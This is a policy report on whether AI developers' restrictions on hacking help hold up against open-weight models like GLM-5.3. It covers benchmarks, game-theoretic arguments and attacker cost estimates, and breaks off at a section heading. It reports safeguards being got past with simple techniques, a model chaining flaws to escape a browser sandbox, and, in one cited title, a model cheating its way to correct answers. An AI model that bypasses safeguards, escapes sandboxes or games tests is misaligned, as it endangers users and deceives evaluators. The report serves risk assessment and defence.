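# Can AI developers' restraint on hacking hold when open-weight and less restricted models are available?

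## What it means for an AI developer to hold back cyber capability

Some AI developers limit how much their models will help with hacking. They train the models to refuse, screen users' requests, reserve the strongest tools for vetted users, and occasionally decide not to release a model. Other developers publish capable models that anyone can download. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so it is unclear how much these limits achieve.

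On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The concern was the model's ability to write exploits without human help. An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. Anthropic's testers, whose account the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a weblog, described the model chaining four flaws in a web browser to escape both of the enclosures meant to contain hostile code. The company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had almost never produced a working exploit on its own. Only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

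On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the download for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of the month anyone could download it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build exploits from start to finish, as Mythos Preview could, and that it came without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models at building exploits. Even so, the public could download the same kind of tool less than five months after Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview.

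GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A closed model's parameters stay private, and users reach it only through an interface its developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines the terms this way. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT are closed. Many of the safeguards developers use to limit misuse work at the interface and have no effect on a copy running on someone else's machine.

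### One skill, two uses

Holding back is harder because attack and defence mostly require the same abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, calls cyber skill inherently dual-use, because attackers and the people who patch weaknesses need the same ability to find them.

A case in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how completely defensive and offensive security work can overlap. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found that V8 skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If the code then used that number as a position in a list,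 V8 could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The model also found a second flaw that allowed it to escape the sandbox around V8's memory. OpenAI reported the findings to Google, which issued a fix. An attacker would have read the same code and written much the same test code, but would not have reported the flaws.

A refusal can therefore block someone who is defending a network. Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many of the systems developers have built since then are meant to tell defenders and attackers apart.

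### Forms of restraint, from weakest to strongest

The mildest measure is to train the model to refuse certain requests, which requires only control over training. OpenAI does this, and in August it measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them. When OpenAI removed the outer layer of screening, as it does for some vetted users, the figure rose only to 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model but trained to refuse less, complied with 95%. These figures don't measure how well the refusals hold up against a user who tries to trick the model. Z.ai also added safeguards to GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,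 Cybersecurity* reported, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in most of their simulated tests.

Request filters and monitoring use a second program to read what goes in and out of the model, block some of it, and flag accounts for human review. The developer has to control, or at least see into, the computers on which the model runs, so these safeguards don't work when strangers run the model on their own machines. Anthropic relies on such filters and requires members of its programme for security professionals to let it retain their data, with some exemptions. Monitoring can be limited even on a partner's computers. In October Anthropic kept that programme off Amazon's Bedrock cloud service for most customers because Bedrock did not yet support human review of flagged activity.

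Under trusted access, a developer offers stronger models, or models with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. The developer has to know who its users are and be able to stop them from passing the access on. Anthropic and OpenAI both run large schemes like this.

In a staged release, selected users get the model first and others get it later. The developer must control the date of the wider release and believe that something useful will happen before then. OpenAI is staging the release of its newest security model, which it introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and has so far opened only to organisations that receive separate approval. Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3, publishing the weights after two weeks. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic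 require for their most capable exploit-finding models.

Data filtering aims to keep a model from ever acquiring the skill. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, which requires control over all of that data. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, but it targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, not hacking. Hacking looks harder to filter out. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to later training on the same base model, and reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew as well. A developer that wanted to prevent this would have to filter the practice tasks as well as the training text, and some of the skill probably comes with being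 good at programming, which no developer wants to remove.

The strongest measure is not to release the model at all, which means protecting the weights from theft and forgoing the revenue. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that in August OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra could develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". By the end of November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra among the models available with standard safeguards. Anthropic's outright hold also ended within the year. It is still the nearest current example because it reserves its Mythos models for approved users, but it now gives this trusted access on a fairly large scale.

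### What the programmes for vetted users allow now

The terms of both schemes have changed several times in 2026. The table shows how they stood around the start of December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak access rules.

| | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI, Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Daybreak Blue: much the same defensive work |
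| Organisations only | Red Team Access: authorised break-in tests and exploit development, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red: advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research, with specialised cyber models |
| Further approval needed | Specialized Access: testing critical infrastructure such as power grids, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for approved Red organisations |
| Security work for customers | Only with separate approval | Not permitted under Daybreak access |

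Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to more applicants than the events of April would suggest. An independent researcher can apply with a paid subscription, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. The tier includes the Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and tightly controls its devices, and must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or credit for discovering a security flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

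OpenAI ties its rules more closely to the strength of the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a Blue user faces the same safeguards as the general public, and only Red approval loosens them. Individuals cannot currently apply for Red approval.

Vetted customers still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. In August, OpenAI's contract terms forbade customers to share their access, let the company suspend it at its sole discretion, and barred even approved government users from offensive operations. These controls all depend on the developer's ability to monitor and close customers' accounts.

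### Preventing, delaying and refusing on principle

People defend these measures with three claims that need separating, because different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that restraint prevents attacks. This is true only if attackers who are turned away cannot get the same help elsewhere. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on securing systems instead. The developers themselves promise less than prevention. In its application form for trusted access, OpenAI says it does not expect its checks to stop all misuse, only to reduce the risk considerably. A refusal may still stop an attacker who is too lazy or unskilled to run a model at home. But the claim that restraint stops capable attackers has looked weak since August.

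A more modest claim is that restraint delays attacks, which is the case Anthropic actually made for limiting Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues had expected other models to catch up. They describe the limited release as giving defenders a "head start", during which trusted users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. On this view, the arrival of GLM-5.3 ended the head start but doesn't show that the policy failed. The policy's success depends on how long the head start lasted and whether defenders fixed enough flaws during it, both of which can be measured.

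The remaining claim is that a developer should not supply attack tools, regardless of what others do. Someone can hold this view while accepting that attackers will go elsewhere, so no count of attacks prevented or delayed could refute it. Few of the measures described above rest on this claim. Anthropic and OpenAI argue from risk, and they have changed which users get which capabilities as their estimates of the risk and of their own safeguards have changed. The bans that apply in every tier come closest to resting on it. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion whether or not a rival's model would help with it.

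### What the word "taboo" would require

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. Before calling restraint on cyber capability a taboo, one would want to find that nearly every capable developer observes it and that a developer that broke it would be seriously shamed, including by people who do not compete with it.

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but each firm wrote its own framework and set its own thresholds. Amazon's threshold covers a model that gives a moderately skilled person material help in discovering and exploiting valuable new security flaws. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that can carry out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network by itself. A model could easily cross Amazon's threshold without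 reaching Meta's. Many of the thresholds also depend on words such as "significant", so each developer has to judge whether its own model has crossed them. The frameworks are voluntary, and a company can revise its own without asking anyone.

Evidence of shame is even harder to find. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably make the threats much worse, and Anthropic published its criticism in September, but both companies compete with Z.ai. DeepLearning.AI, an education company that reported the risks in some detail, ended its article on GLM-5.3 with "Keep the new models coming!" Z.ai advertised the cyber scores near the top of the model card, and users downloaded the weights more than 410,000 times in one month.

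It is also unclear what the taboo would forbid. Anthropic and OpenAI build models that write exploits and offer these models to customers, and OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% compliance rate as a selling point. A ban on the capability itself would apply to both companies as well as Z.ai. Current practice could at most become a rule against giving exploit-writing models to people the developer cannot identify, and every publisher of a capable open-weight model would break that rule.

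## When one developer's restraint protects and when it does not

The harm one such publisher does depends on how different developers' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions can add up to a shared good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer security, using city walls as an example. If an enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point, everyone's safety depends on the builder who does the least, and safety is a weakest-link good. If safety depends on the strength of the whole wall, the builders' efforts add together. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough, and safety is a best-shot good.

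### Weakest links and best shots

Keeping a capability away from every attacker is a weakest-link good, which means its success depends on the least restrained developer. If nine developers withhold a model that writes exploits and a tenth publishes one, attackers can use the tenth developer's model. Protecting weights from theft works the same way, because attackers need only one stolen copy.

Finding and fixing flaws is different. Once somebody has found a particular bug and the software's maker has fixed it, nobody needs to find it again. For any one bug only the best searcher counts, and across all the world's software the searchers' efforts sum. When OpenAI's researchers found the holes in V8, Chrome's users stood to gain whether or not any other developer had looked. (Users still have to install the fix, and there the weak links return.)

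In August, GLM-5.3 largely ended the benefit of withholding Claude Mythos Preview, but any flaws trusted users had already found and fixed stayed fixed.

Varian shows that the party with the least to gain, relative to its costs, sets the level of a weakest-link good. Adding parties makes things worse, because any newcomer might be the one with the least to gain. Experimental results are more hopeful. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. But everyone in a public-goods game gains when the good is supplied, whereas a developer that wins customers by publishing its weights may not see itself as gaining from restraint.

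Varian finds that if the parties move in turn and can see each other, nobody has a reason to try harder than the party that cares least. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks in general, similarly warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and some of its commitments now apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

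Pure weakest-link goods are an extreme case. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, also analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Restraint on hacking is a weaker-link good as long as the published model is worse or harder to use than the withheld one.

### The chance that somebody releases

If each of *n* developers independently publishes a dangerous model with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With eight developers and a 10% chance each, that is 57%.

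If one of the eight developers rules out publishing, the chance of a release falls only from 57% to 52%. If all eight halve their chance of publishing, it falls to 34%. The 57% is also the lowest figure for an average chance of 10% per developer, and the same average can give a much higher one. For example, if seven developers would never publish and the eighth has an 80% chance of doing so, the average is still 10%, but the chance of a release is 80%.

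Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem arises even when everyone means well. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for everybody. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%.

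If only one agent wants to publish, that is evidence that it has misjudged, so a careful agent should require more than a positive estimate of the value of publishing. In one of the paper's worked cases, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. The model leaves out real developers' commercial reasons to publish, which make a release even more likely.

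The assumption of independence fits AI developers poorly. If all eight rely on the same tests and always reach the same verdict, the chance of a release drops to 10%, but when the verdict is wrong, all eight publish. Developers also react to each other. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August. When Anthropic loosened its own policy, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change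 as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Such reactions leave the chance of a first release at 57% but affect how many releases follow. If one release raises the other seven developers' chances from 10% to 30% each, the expected number of further releases rises from less than one to about two. Restraint could in principle spread the same way.

This matters only if publishing does more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, bases its argument on that concession. Whether publishing a hacking model does more harm than good is an open question, because it also helps defenders whose requests closed models refuse.

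### What an attacker loses by switching

The release formula treats a capability as either released or unreleased, but for attackers, availability is a matter of degree. Suppose an attacker picks the available model with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success times the payoff, minus the cost. The figures below are illustrative and assume a payoff of $1,000.

| Model used | Chance of success | Cost | Expected net gain |
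|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model, if the attacker could use it | 0.6 | $85 | $515 |
| Open-weight model, while it is behind | 0.1 | $46 | $54 |
| Open-weight model, once it has caught up | 0.6 | $46 | $554 |

While the open-weight model is behind, restraint costs this attacker $461. Each percentage point of improvement in the open model's success rate reduces that loss by $10. The loss reaches zero at a success rate of about 0.56, slightly before the models are equal, because the open model is cheaper to run. At 0.6, the attacker would choose the open model even if the restricted one were available, so restraint costs the attacker nothing.

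Using the same numbers, an attack with the restricted model becomes profitable at a payoff of about $142, while one with the weaker open model loses money unless the payoff exceeds $460. Restraint therefore prevents attacks with payoffs between those two amounts and makes larger ones less profitable.

Attackers who can keep trying until they succeed lose less when they are denied the restricted model. If each attempt is independent, the open model needs ten attempts on average and costs $460, while the restricted one costs about $142. The $318 difference is the same whether the prize is $1,000 or $1 million, and it is negligible to a state or a criminal group seeking a large ransom. In practice, the loss could be much larger, because a model that fails against a well-built system may fail every time, and failed attempts can alert the defender.

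Attackers can also try to bypass the restricted model's safeguards. If a stolen account or a trick costs an extra $200, the attacker still nets $315, far more than the open model offers, so restraint has reduced the attacker's profit by only $200. Restraint can't reduce that profit by more than the cheaper option costs the attacker, whether that is bypassing the safeguards or switching to the open model. A developer with weak safeguards therefore gains little from its rivals' restraint, and even excellent safeguards help little once a good open model exists. The size and duration of the gap between the models depend on measured prices and lags, and real attackers may not weigh their options this carefully.

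### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with the other tools they have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing open-weight models based on this idea. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easily defenders could adapt, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

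In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to the automated search for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had "fuzzers", programs that feed software unexpected inputs until it breaks, and free break-in toolkits such as Metasploit. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search for flaws from a defender's.

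That verdict explicitly depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. An open model that builds exploits from start to finish is a different threat from the one assessed, and it puts the last condition in doubt. Trusted access can be read as an attempt to maintain the first.

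Critics mostly object to the baseline, because comparing each release only with the one before hides the total increase in risk. Suppose each new open model raises the attacker's chance of success by five percentage points. In the example above, each release adds only $50 to the expected takings, which looks minor. After ten releases, the chance has risen from 0.1 to 0.6 and the expected takings have risen by $500. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this gradual increase to boiling a frog slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, which is worse for open weights because nobody can withdraw them.

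Including rivals' future models in the baseline is riskier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Some developers allow comparisons with competitors. Google DeepMind's framework permits them as a justification for deploying a model, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for it.

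A fixed baseline avoids this drift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for particular attacks, such as ransomware against a small business. It estimates the risk first with no significant help from AI and then with every attacker in the scenario using AI fully. The difference is the total risk AI has added, which a government would want to know, but a developer needs the moving baseline to estimate what one more release would add. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and users can make a model more dangerous after its release by training it further.

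### "Someone else will do it anyway"

If a release adds almost no risk, a developer may conclude that it has no reason to hold back. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, begins with the same argument, made by a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else would do the job.

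*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) defends a careful version of this reasoning. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker saves only one additional life a week by taking the job. By the same reasoning, an engineer who takes a job at an oil company does not add the company's emissions to the world, because another engineer would have taken the job. MacAskill does not extend the defence to careers such as contract killing.

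The argument that "someone else will supply it" depends on how good the replacement is. In the illustrative example, the weaker open model gives the attacker about a tenth of the help the restricted one would, so withholding the restricted model denies the attacker about nine-tenths of that help. The argument becomes true when the open model catches up. A developer that used it in April 2026 to justify publishing a model like Mythos Preview would have been relying on a substitute that the public did not yet have.

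The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a post in a chemical weapons factory and knows that a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. George can keep the other chemist out by accepting, but a developer that publishes a model doesn't stop its rivals from publishing theirs. The claim that it is better for a responsible company to go first therefore gives little support to releasing a dangerous model, though it may support staying at the forefront of research.

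Predicting that others will go ahead can also help make it true. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about imaginary companies racing to build emulations of human brains: if every company acts on the fear that others will go ahead, they create the race they fear. Glover also allowed for what he called spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference influences what other people do, according to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). This objection is stronger against developers that others watch closely than against a small developer whose choices no rival would notice.

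A developer can be complicit in a crime even if releasing its model didn't change the outcome. If a criminal uses a company's model to break into a hospital, the company has contributed to the break-in regardless of whether other models were available, just as a getaway driver takes part in a robbery even if another driver could have done the job. But complicity depends heavily on what the supplier knew or should have known, and most users of a general-purpose model are not criminals. Avoiding complicity is therefore a good reason to ban extortionists and vet people who ask for exploits, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model from everyone, especially as MacAskill argues that a large enough benefit can justify harm that one foresees but does not intend.

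Williams argued that making the weapons would violate George's deepest commitments, whoever else might make them. MacAskill replies that such reasons apply only to people who hold the commitment, and only if it does not rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working in the cotton firm his father co-owned, but he did it to pay for Marx's research, and few would say he lacked integrity. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell exploit-writing models, so the most they could claim is a commitment against giving them to strangers. A company may keep that commitment even when it protects nobody, but doing so also hurts defenders who cannot pass the vetting and have to work with a weaker model.

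## How far open-weight models trail the restricted ones

How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the restricted ones. The usual measure is capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates made since July 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months, but the same open-weight model can appear to match the leading models on one test and trail them by most of a year on another.

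### Turning scores into months

To measure the lag, testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and to closed models with different release dates. They find the earliest closed model that does as well as the open one and subtract its release date from the open model's. If an open model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

Closed models improve in jumps, so the same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in skill. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. An open model four months behind might be only slightly worse than the leaders, or it might lack the one ability that matters. The lag is also measured from the closed model that an open model has already matched, so it doesn't show when an open model will match today's best.

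The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measures the gap in ability. It combines results from several benchmarks using a method based on item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In the simplest version of the method, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

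Suppose a model solves a task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points below it has odds of 1 to 10 and solves the task about 9% of the time. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, the weaker one succeeds 47% of the time. The same gap therefore looks much larger on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### The open models of June and July

AISI's July estimate rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five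 months older. GLM-5.2 kept up at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the most dangerous skills.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model carries out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts after the attacker has got into the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so overall it only matched Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

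AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and found the model's cyber skill close to that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. But during those four months Mythos Preview made a jump in exploit-building that open-weight models had still not matched in June.

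CAISI's scores on ExploitBench show how large the jump was. Carnegie Mellon University researchers built the benchmark from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome where OpenAI's researchers found their holes. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 kinds of flags, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to reading and writing memory at will and running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of available flags a model collects, so a model can score fairly well without finishing an exploit. GLM-5.2 collected 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

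CAISI also used 285 difficult hacking puzzles, of which GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 about 71%. In odds, that is 0.65 against 2.4, a ratio of 3.7, or roughly 230 points on the 400-point scale. (CAISI's own aggregate takes account of each task's difficulty and covers more benchmarks, so this is only a rough conversion.)

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It collected 32% of the ExploitBench flags. But it never managed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

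K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April. K3 was further behind in reliability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts in May. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

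### What the attempts cost

The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The worked example of the attacker above uses the first two figures.

Cost depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task as well as the price per token, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro's cost advantage shrinks from about 71-fold per run to about 45-fold per solved task, which suggests that it used more tokens to solve them. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may differ.

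An attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus, but the extra runs help only if V4-Pro's failures are due to chance.

### GLM-5.3 and the disappearing gap in exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Moonshot released K3. In Z.ai's own testing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). If Z.ai scored the test as CAISI does, GLM-5.3 was within three percentage points of Mythos Preview.

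Outside testers confirmed most of this. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The skill also carries over to real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 build working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

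Open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview in building exploits by just under five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. This is the most important lag figure because the ability to build exploits is what led Anthropic to restrict its model.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on long attacks. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depend on each other, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests. Irregular had seen closed models make the same kind of progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. It did not say that the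 two models were equally good, so eight months is only a hint of the lag on long attacks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, which has a general version and a cyber version. On the general version, which covers all kinds of ability, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer on the cyber version. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that version, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

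Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months before. Counting back from that date gives late March to late April, which includes the announcement of Mythos Preview, so Epoch's estimate agrees with Anthropic's tests. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August would give January or February, the time of Opus 4.6, and the estimate and the tests would disagree badly.

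The time from the closed release to the open one is how long defenders had to prepare. Counting from the closed release to today instead gives the age of the best tools an attacker can download, which grows daily until someone publishes a better model. Epoch's October figure predates the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November after filtering cyberattack material out of the model's training data.

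| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's pooled cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | just under 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

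### The lag for someone without approval

These comparisons all measure what the models can do. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full ability, but most of the public can't use them that way.

An attacker without an approved account therefore has to choose between the open-weight model and a closed model that mostly refuses. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 may already be the best tool available to this attacker, even though published estimates put it half a year behind. The lag still matters to defenders because it is how long those with approved access have the stronger tool to themselves.

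### Where the closed models have got to

Closed models have improved since GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into the simulated company network Zero Energy in every run they completed. The earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

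Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones, whose designers planted a route through the network for the attacker to find. Zero Energy is a hardened network with no such route, and the two models had to do original security research to get in. Some conditions favored the models: the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended.

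If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would do the same between about April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report. It could be somewhat earlier, because GPT-6 Astra already shared the top of Epoch's general index on 23 October. This projection rests on a handful of past models. In July AISI warned against a similar projection, saying that its finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind did not predict whether open models would replicate the jumps of April. An open model did replicate the jump in exploits within about a month of that warning.

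### Why the estimates differ

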